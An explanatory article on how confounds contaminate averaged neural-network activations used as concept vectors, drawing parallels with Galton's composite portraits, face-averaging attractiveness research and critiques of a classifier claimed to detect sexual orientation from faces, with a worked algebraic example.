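# Confounding in averaged neural activations used to isolate concepts

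## Averages as a way to find a concept

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, want to know how those numbers relate to human concepts such as sport, truth or anger. One of their simplest methods is averaging. They run the network on many examples of a concept, average the numbers, usually subtract the average over some other examples, and treat the result as the network's representation of the concept. But anything else the examples have in common also enters the average, and sometimes it makes up most of the result.

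ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small case of this. The author ran GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, on a set of sports stories and averaged the numbers at the 29th of its 48 layers. Does that average stand for sport, for stories, or for text in general? To get some idea, the author multiplied it by the matrix that GPT-2 XL uses to turn its internal numbers into scores for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and listed the eight tokens with the highest scores. The list began with "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive" and "immense". Averages over fantasy stories and over science fiction gave the same first seven tokens in the same order.

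The author then subtracted the average over a sample of ordinary training text. Fantasy now gave "Elven", "realms" and "magical", and science fiction gave "cosmic" and "interstellar". Sport gave "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "grit", which sounds more like dramatic writing than sport. When the author instead subtracted the average over stories of many genres, sport gave "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The author interpreted the original sports average as a sum of three parts (sport, stories, and a centre common to all text), and thought each subtraction removed whatever the subtracted texts had in common with the sports stories.

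The post calls this evidence anecdotal. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) reports the same useless tokens for the three raw averages at the same layer. But in its table, subtracting the training-text average was enough to produce "victorious", "triumph" and "cheering" for sport. Both accounts therefore show the raw average failing, but the evidence that subtracting the training-text average is not enough is weak.

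### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. Researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the activations of most interest are in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running total. Each token starts as a vector called its embedding, and each layer computes an output from the current total and adds it back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

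Averaging makes sense as a way to find a concept only if the concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in this space. Word embeddings provided early evidence that some concepts do, since the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also describes the strong version as almost certainly false for transformers, but argues that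 directions approximate enough concepts to justify the continued use of linear methods.

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is hard to refute, but it gives little assurance in any particular case. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Comparing averages can't show whether a concept is represented linearly either. Two groups of activations almost always have different means, so the method returns a direction whether or not the network has one for the concept.

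### The recipe

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that a researcher takes to represent a concept. Researchers usually find one in four steps.

1. Choose target examples, which express the concept, and a comparison set, whose average will be subtracted.
2. Run the network on all of them and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Average the activations within each group.
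4. Subtract the comparison average from the target average.

With $n_+$ target activations $a_i^+$ and $n_-$ comparison activations $a_j^-$, the result is the difference of means:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a_j^-$$

The datasets can be small. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering with them, used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Researchers have applied the same method to truth, sentiment, refusal and, in Anthropic's model Claude, emotions.

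The second step takes more judgement than it seems to. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 models. To choose which activations to use, they ran a model on a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a true one (Toronto is in Canada). Replacing activations at the last word and the full stop strongly affected whether the model answered TRUE or FALSE. They used the activations at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" sat together whether or not they were true.

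Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with early layers in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They wanted vectors for reasoning habits such as backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another. GPT-4o labelled the relevant passages in 500 reasoning chains. The researchers then computed a candidate vector at every layer and estimated how much each one affected the model's next-token predictions. They excluded early layers where the vectors correlated strongly with token embeddings, because those vectors mostly track particular words.

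The comparison set can consist of opposites, neutral texts or everything else. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes between subtracting negative sentiment from positive, which contrasts two poles, and subtracting text without sentiment, which contrasts presence with absence. For sport in news articles, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares a contrast with all other topics to a contrast with a single one, and reports that the single contrast gave more specific vectors. Venhoff and colleagues had no matched examples without backtracking, so they subtracted the average over their full dataset. This gives a shorter vector in the same direction as subtracting the average of the non-target examples, because if target examples make up a share $p$ of a dataset, then $\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{rest}})$.

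If every target example has a partner in the comparison set, the difference of means equals the average of the differences within pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this design is attractive because subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. All other differences between them remain, including unwanted ones.

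Some methods skip the subtraction. *NEAT* (2025), a method for finding the neurons tied to a concept, averages last-layer activations over all tokens and all examples and uses the result directly. This is a one-group average. Jorgensen and colleagues show with a short calculation what is wrong with it as a vector for steering. They write each activation as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the concept, $\alpha_i$ its strength in example $i$, $b$ an offset that all text shares, and $v_i$ whatever is peculiar to the example. If the $v_i$ are independent and scatter around zero, they average out as examples accumulate. The offset doesn't. The average tends to $\alpha f + b$, and in the models they examined $b$ is large, which accounts for "unthinkable" and "enormous" at the top of three different lists. In one of their tests, they added averaged vectors to the model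 GPT-J-6B to make it perform tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 the raw average gave 29.2% accuracy over six tasks, and the average with the offset removed gave 45.7%, although removing it didn't help at every layer.

The equation has no term for an attribute that all the target examples share and ordinary text lacks, such as being a story, so any such attribute becomes part of $f$.

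### Detecting, steering and the trained alternative

Researchers use a concept vector $v$ as a probe to detect the concept or to steer the model. To detect the concept, they take the dot product $h \cdot v$ of a new activation $h$ with the vector and treat a high value as a sign that the concept is present. Wu and colleagues score every token of a text this way and keep the highest score. To steer, researchers add the vector to activations while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Jorgensen and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B the opening of a story about a boy kicking a football. Without steering, the model continued with the boy's hopes of becoming a professional player, but when they added a fantasy vector, it wrote that he found a magical fairy in the garden.

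Success at detecting a concept is weak evidence of success at steering a model with it, and vice versa. On AxBench, the difference of means was among the best methods for detection, but prompting the model steered it better than every activation-based method.

A probe can also come from training. Logistic regression, the usual choice, adjusts a vector of weights $w$ until $h \cdot w$ separates the two groups as well as possible. The readout has the same form, but $w$ and the difference of means can point in quite different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical case. Suppose truth has one direction, another feature has a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first, and that feature varies among true and false statements alike. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to avoid interference from the second feature. The resulting $w$ separates the groups well but no longer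 points in the direction activations move when a statement goes from false to true. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses terms from neuroimaging to distinguish the two vectors. It calls the trained probe a filter, which is good for reading a concept out, and the difference of means a pattern, which describes how the concept shows up in the activations.

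The distinction had a large effect in one of Marks and Tegmark's experiments. They built both kinds of vector from statements about cities, then added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. The logistic-regression vector scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

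The difference of means is also more stable than the weights of a trained classifier. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares vectors refitted on overlapping subsets of the same data by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between the least similar pair of refits in each case had a median of 0.99 for the difference of means and 0.82 to 0.84 for the trained weights. A stable direction can still be confounded if the examples are badly chosen. The difference of means includes any attribute that one group has more of, whereas a trained classifier can in principle learn to discount such an attribute if it varies within both groups.

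### Systematic and chance differences

A confound is an attribute other than the target concept that differs between the groups being averaged. Its imbalance is the share of target examples that have it minus the share of comparison examples that have it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation in which a vector for age, computed from examples where most of the old people are men, changes a person's gender along with their age. If 90% of the old people and 50% of the young people were men, the imbalance would be 0.4. If 90% of both groups were men, the imbalance would be zero, and the effect of gender would cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

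Even careful designs can have large imbalances. In AxBench, the target examples for a concept from computer code all answer instructions about code, but only 15% of the instructions in the comparison set, which all concepts share, are about code, so the imbalance is 0.85. The imbalance in authorship is 1, because GPT-4o mini wrote all the target responses and the model under study wrote all the comparison responses. How much either imbalance changes the vectors depends on how strongly the model's activations vary with genre and authorship. Averaging over more examples from these two groups cannot separate a concept from the style of the model that wrote its examples.

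These differences are systematic. They come from how the researcher chose the examples, so adding more examples chosen the same way does not remove them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a direct test on ten AxBench concepts. The experimenters sorted instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. On the skewed set, a concept vector made by subtracting the overall average had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for the topic. The vector largely represented the topic, and a dataset ten times as large with the same skew would have given much the same vector with more precision.

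Chance differences arise even when the selection is fair. Twenty sports stories may happen to include more sad endings than the twenty stories in the comparison set, and the vector will lean a little toward sadness. Such differences shrink with more data. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies vectors that separate examples of a concept from $N$ randomly drawn comparison examples. It proves that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, both for logistic regression and for the difference of means, and its experiments on images, tables and text agree. Halving the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, therefore takes four times as many comparison examples.

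Their result applies only to the comparison examples. The concept examples stay fixed because labelled ones are hard to obtain; a typical concept in the image collection they use has about 50. As $N$ grows, the vector converges to the direction that separates those 50 images from everything else. If most of the striped images happen to show animals, that direction combines stripes and animals. A chance pattern in the fixed set therefore has the same effect as a systematic difference, and repeating the calculation with new comparison examples won't reveal it, because every repetition uses the same 50 images.

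A composite face, made by averaging aligned photographs of several people as Francis Galton did in the nineteenth century, is a visible counterpart of a one-group average. Features that the sitters share remain, and the rest blurs. If most of the sitters have beards, the composite has one too, whatever trait the photographer chose them for. A viewer can see the beard in the composite but can't tell what an averaged activation represents by looking at it. Listing the tokens with the highest scores is a partial substitute for looking, and for the sports stories it reduced a vector of 1,600 numbers to eight words.

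## Composite faces from Galton to computer morphing

Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity and statistics, showed his first composite faces to the Anthropological Institute in London in 1878. He wanted a reliable way to extract the typical features of a group of people from their photographs. Galton explained in *Composite Portraits* (1878) that artists could imagine a typical face, but a few striking cases tended to bias them, and no two artists agreed. He thought a camera would do better because it was mechanical.

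Galton first aligned the faces. He laid a plate with a window crossed by two threads over each photograph, and turned the plate until one thread ran through both pupils and the other passed midway between them. He then pricked a hole on either side so that he could hang all the portraits on the same pair of pins, one behind the other, with the eyes in the same place. If a normal picture needed 80 seconds of exposure and he had eight portraits, he exposed a single photographic plate to each portrait for ten seconds, so each face supplied about an eighth of the light. He could give a portrait double weight by doubling its time.

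In Galton's composites, outlines that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp. Galton noted that the width of a blurred outline measured how much the sitters differed, just as the scatter of shots on a target measures the skill of the marksmen. He also tested whether the order of the portraits mattered by combining three of them in all six orders. At least four of the six results looked closely alike, although he gave the later portraits longer exposures in this test.

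The sitters had to face the same way under the same light. Galton's *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883) gives the example of lighting every portrait from the right, which makes the composite appear lit from the right as well. Viewers can easily tell that the shadow on the left cheek is not a characteristic of the group, but averaging preserves it in the same way as a shared jaw shape.

### What Galton saw in criminals

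The idea for the composites came out of work on prisoners. Sir Edmund Du Cane, who ran the English prisons, gave Galton a large collection of photographs and asked him whether particular types of face went with particular kinds of crime. In the discussion after the 1878 paper, Du Cane said he expected any feature that distinguished criminals to appear in the composite as a clear line, while everything else would blur.

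A clear line in the composite marks a feature that the criminals share, but everyone else may share it too. Galton averaged only criminals, so his composite couldn't show whether a feature was specific to them.

Galton's first composites combined the faces of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. The composite faces were better looking than the individual ones. Galton wrote that the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared and that the common humanity underneath had prevailed, but he still thought the composites represented "the man who is liable to fall into crime". Hyde Clarke, another speaker in the discussion, said instead that the averaging had eliminated the criminal characteristics and left a natural type of man. Clarke's reading fits the pictures better. It also matches the raw averages from GPT-2 XL, which mostly reflected what all text has in common.

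Galton then looked for types within the groups. *Inquiries into Human Faculty* presents composites of two "coarse and low types" of criminal face, from photographs of violent offenders and of thieves, and contrasts them with a composite of soldiers from the Royal Engineers. He saw vigour, resolution, intelligence and frankness in the soldiers. He proposed using such central types as a guide for improving "the English race", by encouraging people close to the type to have children and restraining those far from it.

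The contrast between soldiers and criminals is an early comparison of two averages, and the groups differed in many ways besides criminality. The soldiers were engineers who had met the physical and mental requirements of a select corps, and Galton used only a selection of the 36 privates available to him. Prison authorities had the criminals photographed for identification. Galton also chose some of the criminal portraits because they resembled one another, so the distinctive look of the resulting composite depended partly on his choices.

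Galton wrote that if different batches of people from the same group gave much the same composite, the result was sound, and he called this "a perfect test of truth in all statistical conclusions". In one of his later series, three composites of entirely different sets of criminals looked to him as alike as brothers. Such agreement is good evidence that the result is not due to chance. But if the same person selects every batch from the same prison files using the same judgment, the composites will also share the effects of that selection.

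Galton got mixed results with other groups. In *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps*, part of his memoirs, Galton (1909) recalled that his composites of patients with consumption (tuberculosis) showed two contrasting types, one fine and attenuated, the other coarse and blunted. Patients at the Hanwell asylum had features that were irregular in such different ways that they would not blend. *Discover* magazine (2000) summed up his search for group types by noting that his average criminal looked rather like his average vegetarian.

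Many years after his first composites, Galton also tried subtraction, which he called analytical photography. He placed a negative of a composite in front of a positive portrait of one of the people in it. The two should have cancelled wherever the person was typical, leaving only what was peculiar to that face. The method worked optically, but the picture was a jumble, with "the non-essentials being as strongly marked as the essentials", and he gave it up. Subtraction removed what the portrait shared with the group, but it did not separate important features of the face from accidents of the photograph.

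Viewers have to interpret even a clear composite. Galton had an engraver copy a composite of three men for printing, and the engraving looked exactly like one of them, whom the engraver had never seen. Galton took this as proof that the composite contained all three faces. It also means that a careful observer saw one particular man in a picture that Galton considered no more like him than like the other two.

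### Composites as general ideas

Galton thought the composites might explain how people form general concepts. In his lecture *Generic Images* (1879), he argued that general impressions are blended memories. Each experience leaves a trace, similar traces reinforce one another, and the mind forms something like a composite photograph. He regarded the photographs as a convenient model because one can examine them at leisure, unlike a passing mental image.

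Galton called the process of making composite faces "pictorial statistics". He said the average height of even a dozen men of the same race hardly changes from one dozen to the next, and that the same should hold for each feature and for the features' relative positions. He considered composites more informative than ordinary averages because their blur preserves some information about how the individuals vary. A concept vector records only the mean, so it lacks this information.

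In a passage quoted in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, Galton warned that badly sorted portraits produce "monstrous composites", and concluded that errors in people's general impressions should surprise nobody. His warning applied to groups too mixed to blend. The prison photographs blended well and produced a convincing composite, but it remained unclear why the faces resembled each other.

### How computer morphing works

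Galton's faces lined up at the pupils but only roughly elsewhere. If one sitter had a long chin and another a short one, the composite had two faint chins. The editor who printed a later communication by Galton, in *Composite Portraiture*, said the older method put too much emphasis on "uniformity in a single respect".

Morphing software solves this by treating a face's shape and colouring separately. *A cognitive template for human face detection* (Prunty, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version, which has four steps.

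1. Mark corresponding landmarks on every face, such as the pupils, the corners of the mouth and points along the jaw. The list of their coordinates is the shape $s_i$ of face $i$.
2. Average the coordinates to get the average shape, $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$.
3. Warp each photograph, stretching and squeezing it until its landmarks sit at the average positions.
4. Average the colours of the warped photographs at each pixel.

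If $W_i(p)$ is the point in photograph $I_i$ that corresponds to point $p$ in the average shape, the fourth step gives the colour

$$\bar{t}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\big(W_i(p)\big)$$

The software can align only the parts of the face that have landmarks. Automatic templates usually mark the lower face and the features inside it but not the hairline, ears or neck, so those parts still blur. Averaging the landmark coordinates keeps proportions that the faces share and loses individual ones. It also keeps a shared head tilt or smile, since both move the landmarks. Warping then removes each person's own face shape from the photograph, which is why modern composites are much sharper than Galton's.

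The last step keeps any colouring the faces share, including make-up and the direction of the light. It discards fine detail, because one person's mole or wrinkle falls on another person's clear skin, so the complexion comes out smoother than almost anyone's. Some software then puts back a typical amount of texture, which makes the skin and beards look more realistic but can leave lines across the forehead if some sitters had a fringe.

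Researchers can also use the difference between two composites to change a third face. They subtract the average shape of neutral faces from the average shape of smiling ones, then add some fraction of the result to the new face. This makes any face look more cheerful, even one that already has a broad grin. Blending the new face with the smiling composite would instead pull it halfway towards the composite, so a very broad grin would shrink. Steering a model with a difference of means is the same operation as adding the difference between composites.

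### Are average faces attractive?

Galton noticed that composites were better looking than the people in them, and he attributed this to the loss of irregularities that "variously blemish" individual faces. A century later this remark led to a long dispute over what an average contains, mostly about attributes that averaging introduces whether or not the researcher wants them.

Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, tested whether people find a face attractive when it is close to the population average. Their reasons were that natural selection might favour average features and that the mind might respond well to a face that resembles its stored prototype. They digitised 192 photographs, in three samples of men and three of women, and averaged the grey value of each pixel over 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 faces. About 300 adults rated the individual faces and the composites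 on a five-point scale.

The raters judged the composites more attractive than almost all the individual faces in them, and the ratings rose with the number of faces in the composite. This looks like a dose-response relationship, in which more averaging produces more attractiveness. Langlois and Roggman took the results as support for their hypothesis.

Adding faces to a composite brings it closer to the population average, but it also smooths the skin and makes the face more symmetrical, as Alley and Cunningham (1991) pointed out in *Averaged Faces Are Attractive, but Very Attractive Faces Are Not Average*. For example, a nose that leans left and one that leans right average to a straight nose. Both effects grow as more faces are added. Averageness, smooth skin and symmetry therefore explain the rising ratings equally well, and repeating the study with a thousand faces wouldn't have separated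 them.

With computer graphics, Benson and Perrett (1992) could treat skin texture and face shape separately, as the first objection required. Line drawings also avoid the objection because they have no skin to smooth. Raters found composites of line drawings more attractive and less distinctive than the individual drawings. So smoothing can't fully explain why composites are rated as more attractive, although it may well have raised the ratings of the photographic ones.

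The question of symmetry took longer to settle. Langlois, Roggman and Musselman (1994), in *What Is Average and What Is Not Average About Attractive Faces?*, rejected several alternative explanations, including symmetry. To test it, they cut images of faces down the middle and joined each half to its mirror image, making two perfectly symmetrical faces per person. Raters preferred the original, except for the least attractive faces. A weakness of this test is that mirroring changes proportions as well as symmetry. If a nose sits slightly to the left, one mirrored face gets a nose that is too wide and the other gets one that is too narrow.

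Raters still preferred averaged faces in profile, which is a cleaner case because a face seen from the side has no left and right halves to match.

*Are Average Facial Configurations Attractive Only Because of Their Symmetry?* (Rhodes, Sumich and Byatt, 1999) tested two predictions. If symmetry alone made average faces attractive, averageness should no longer predict attractiveness after controlling statistically for symmetry. Moving a face towards or away from the average should also stop affecting its ratings when all versions of the face are perfectly symmetrical. Neither prediction held, as averageness and symmetry contributed separately to attractiveness, and the effect of averageness was no smaller in the symmetrical images. This is stronger evidence than the mirrored faces provide, because the images varied in averageness while symmetry stayed constant.

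These experiments support the modest claim that an average shape makes a face more attractive, even without smoother skin or greater symmetry. They don't support the stronger claim in the 1990 paper's title, that attractive faces are *only* average. That claim implies that no face is more attractive than the average, which a different experiment had already tested.

Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, accepted that an average face shape is attractive but asked whether it is the most attractive shape. Face Lab's *The ‘Averageness Hypothesis’ of attractiveness* describes the design. The researchers photographed 60 young women under the same lighting, and one group of people rated the photographs from 1 to 7. The researchers then made a composite of all 60 faces and a composite of the 15 with the highest ratings. For a third image, they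 took the difference in shape between the two composites and exaggerated it:

$$s_{\text{hyper}} = \bar{s}_{15} + k\,(\bar{s}_{15} - \bar{s}_{60})$$

where $k$ sets the amount of exaggeration. A new group of people judged all three images. They found the exaggerated face the most attractive, although it was the furthest of the three from the average shape. They also preferred the composite of 15 to the composite of 60. Smoothing can't account for that preference, because the larger composite should have had the smoother skin. The researchers got the same pattern with Japanese faces and Japanese raters.

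The experiment shows that attractive faces differ from the average in a consistent direction, but it doesn't establish what that direction represents. Compared with the average of all 60 faces, the exaggerated face had larger eyes, a narrower lower jaw and less distance between the nose, mouth and chin, which also make a face look younger. If the raters who chose the 15 most attractive faces preferred youthful ones, the shape difference will include apparent youth, and exaggerating it will exaggerate both attractiveness and youth. That hardly matters in this experiment, because youth may be part of what people find attractive, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted a vector for attractiveness with apparent age held constant.

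Later work also found that the average face is not the most attractive. Perrett and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of sexual dimorphism on facial attractiveness*, feminised or masculinised faces using the difference in shape between the average female and the average male face. People in Britain and Japan preferred feminised faces to average ones, whether the faces were female or male. The preference was stronger when people judged faces from their own population, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people learn some of the cues to attractiveness.

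*Dissociating averageness and attractiveness* (2007) used visual adaptation to test whether attractiveness is closeness to the viewer's current idea of an average face. When people look at faces of a certain kind for a while, similar faces start to look more normal to them. If attractiveness were closeness to average, those faces should also start to look more attractive. In five experiments, judgements of normality shifted as expected, but judgements of attractiveness followed a very different pattern. The experimenters concluded that some features are attractive without being average.

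### Many photographs of one person

Averaging has a better record when all the photographs show the same person. Galton himself had suggested this use, writing that a single photograph catches only one expression and that a composite of many, perhaps taken years apart, should be a better likeness. He mentioned an acquaintance who had used a stereoscope to combine a stern portrait of himself with a smiling one, with curious and effective results.

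Two photographs of the same person can differ more than photographs of two different people. Light from the side changes the apparent shape of the nose, and a turn of the head changes nearly every measurement. Jenkins and Burton (2008), in *100% Accuracy in Automatic Face Recognition*, tried averaging as a remedy. They gave a commercial face-recognition system ordinary photographs of celebrities, and it identified 54% of them. When they gave it an average of several photographs of each celebrity instead, it identified all of them.

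Prunty and colleagues explain that this works because lighting, pose and hairstyle are properties of a particular photograph and don't correlate with the sitter's identity. They vary from picture to picture, so they average out, leaving the information that all the pictures share. The average of one person's photographs also includes what is common to all faces, but that does little harm in recognition, where the system compares one face with others.

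This case is favourable because the researcher knows that all the photographs show the same person, and everything else about them varies. Anything else that stayed constant would remain in the average, such as glasses worn in every picture or the lighting of a single studio session. Researchers working on recognition therefore benefit from varied snapshots, whereas Galton had asked for uniform ones.

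According to earlier work that Prunty and colleagues cite, an average meant to show one person can still look like that person when some photographs of other people are mixed in, even if the average uses only 20 photographs.

Prunty and colleagues then asked how quickly averages of *different* people become stable. They used computer-generated faces, sorted by apparent age, race and sex, and made pairs of averages, with 2 to 40 faces in each average. The two averages in a pair shared no faces. Forty participants decided whether each pair showed the same person or two different people. With 2 faces in each average, they answered "same person" less than 20% of the time. By 20 faces the figure was above 60%, and adding more made little difference.

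Participants also said "same person" more often when all the faces came from one category, such as young white women, than when the averages mixed ages, races and sexes. The gap reached 30 percentage points, and some of it remained even with 40 faces in each average.

This limits what Galton's test with separate batches can show. Averages of as few as 10 to 20 faces tend to look alike, especially when the people come from a narrow group. Two composites of young white women can look like the same woman even if the women in them share no trait beyond youth, race and sex. The same would be true of two composites of thieves from the same prisons.

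Averages of different people's faces can carry information about a trait. Prunty and colleagues write that such an average portrays the most dominant trait the group shares, and they give attractiveness, age and trustworthiness as examples. That trait may be the one for which the researcher chose the faces, but averaging does not guarantee this. Composites made from only a few faces each can also differ noticeably by chance.

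### Composites of faces chosen by a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used a trained classifier to select the faces to average, which people had done by hand in the work described so far. They collected 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people from a US dating website and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they were looking for. They passed the photographs through VGG-Face, an existing network for recognising individuals, and trained a logistic regression on its output.

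Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time, and human judges did so 61% of the time. With five photographs of each man, the classifier's accuracy rose to 91%. The classifier was less accurate for women.

The accuracy does not show which features the classifier used, so Wang and Kosinski built composites from the faces that it rated most and least likely to be gay. The composite gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the composite heterosexual man. Wang and Kosinski considered these differences consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

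Because the faces were chosen by classifier score, the composites represent the two extremes of that score rather than the average gay man and the average heterosexual man on the website. Any attribute that raises the score will be more common at one end than at the other. If glasses raise the score, for example, they will be more common in the top group than among gay men in general. The composites are therefore a reasonable guide to what the classifier responds to, but a poor guide to the size of the differences between gay and heterosexual people.

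Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) examined the composites in an essay, *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They noticed that only the gay man of the two male composites appeared to wear glasses, and only the heterosexual woman of the two female composites wore eye make-up. They then surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits, and found group differences in grooming that matched the pictures. In pairs of one lesbian and one heterosexual woman, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was heterosexual, and tossing a coin if both or neither did, gave the right answer 63% of the time. Six more yes-or-no questions about appearance raised this to 70%.

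The essay attributes a narrow jaw or a long nose, which glasses and eyeshadow don't explain, to camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, and a photograph from above does the reverse. The essay argues that heterosexual men more often photograph themselves from below. If so, a difference in how men hold their phones would look like a difference in skull shape in the composites. Morphing doesn't correct for this, because its landmarks mark where features appear in the picture, which changes with the camera angle.

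Wang and Kosinski replied that they had themselves reported differences in grooming, and had never claimed that the classifier relied on bone structure alone. They had chosen VGG-Face because it was trained to recognise the same person across different photographs, so its output should depend little on lighting, expression or head orientation. A classifier that used only the outline of the face still did better than chance. They also argued that their main concern, the threat to privacy, was the same whether the information came from anatomy or grooming.

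The point about privacy is sound, since someone who wants to identify gay people from their photographs doesn't care which features make it possible. The arguments for anatomy are weaker. Training a network to recognise people teaches it to ignore things that change between photographs of the same person. But glasses, a beard or a favourite camera angle may hardly change, so a network can use them to recognise someone. The outline of the face also depends on camera angle.

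The higher accuracy with five photographs also doesn't show whether the predictions depend on facial structure or on habits. Combining several photographs of one man reduces the influence of anything that varies between them, as averaging did with the celebrities, but it preserves both his habits and his facial structure. Separating the two would require photographs of gay and heterosexual men taken with the same camera at the same angle, without glasses and with similar grooming.

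## What the difference between two averages contains

The dispute over the dating-site composites was about how much of the difference between two averages came from face shape and how much from glasses, make-up and camera angle. The composites alone couldn't show this. For activations, a simple model shows what determines the mix of concept and confounds in the difference, and when a researcher can separate them.

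Suppose that every example starts from a shared baseline $m$, that the concept adds a vector $a$ when it is present, and that the confound adds a vector $b$ when it is present. Everything else is noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with either attribute:

$$h_i = m + C_i\,a + D_i\,b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $D_i$ is defined the same way for the confound. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of equation a forward model because it describes how hidden factors produce the measurements. The paper is about brain recordings, but the algebra is the same for a neural network.

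Let $q_+$ be the share of target examples that have the confound and $q_-$ the share of comparison examples that have it. The two averages tend to

$$\mu_+ = m + a + q_+ b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_- = m + q_- b$$

and the difference of means is

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- = a + (q_+ - q_-)\,b = a + \Delta\, b$$

where $\Delta$ is the imbalance. The baseline cancels, which is the advantage over a one-group average. The confound cancels only if it is equally common in both groups. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects only the chance differences.

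### A worked example

Suppose the concept vector $a$ has length 1, the confound vector $b$ has length 3, and the two are at right angles. The confound is present in 90% of the target examples and 20% of the comparison examples. With the baseline set to zero, and with components along $a$ and $b$ listed in that order, the target average is (1, 2.7) and the comparison average is (0, 0.6). Their difference, (1, 2.1), has a cosine of 0.43 with the concept and 0.90 with the confound, so a researcher who named it after the concept would be naming it after its smaller component.

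With the two vectors at right angles, the cosine with the concept is

$$\cos(v, a) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \Delta^2 \lVert b\rVert^2}}$$

which gives these values for the same two vectors:

| Imbalance | Cosine with the concept | Cosine with the confound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

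The confound dominates once $\Delta\lVert b\rVert$ exceeds $\lVert a\rVert$, which happens here when the imbalance passes one third. The same condition holds when the vectors are not orthogonal. If $\rho$ is the cosine between $a$ and $b$, then the cosine of $v$ with the confound minus its cosine with the concept is $(\Delta\lVert b\rVert - \lVert a\rVert)(1-\rho)/\lVert v\rVert$. Only the first bracket can change sign.

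In AxBench, the imbalance in genre for a code concept was 0.85, so genre dominates the vector if its effect on the activations is more than about 1.2 times as long as the concept's. The imbalance in authorship was 1, so authorship dominates if its effect is any longer than the concept's. Both thresholds are easy to exceed when the concept is narrow, because a model's activations may well differ more between code and ordinary prose than between two kinds of code.

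If the confound's effect partly opposes the concept's, the difference of means can point away from the concept. For example, with a cosine of −2/3 between $a$ and $b$ and an imbalance of 0.7, the dot product $v \cdot a$ is $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$. Adding $v$ to the activations would move them backwards along the concept's direction.

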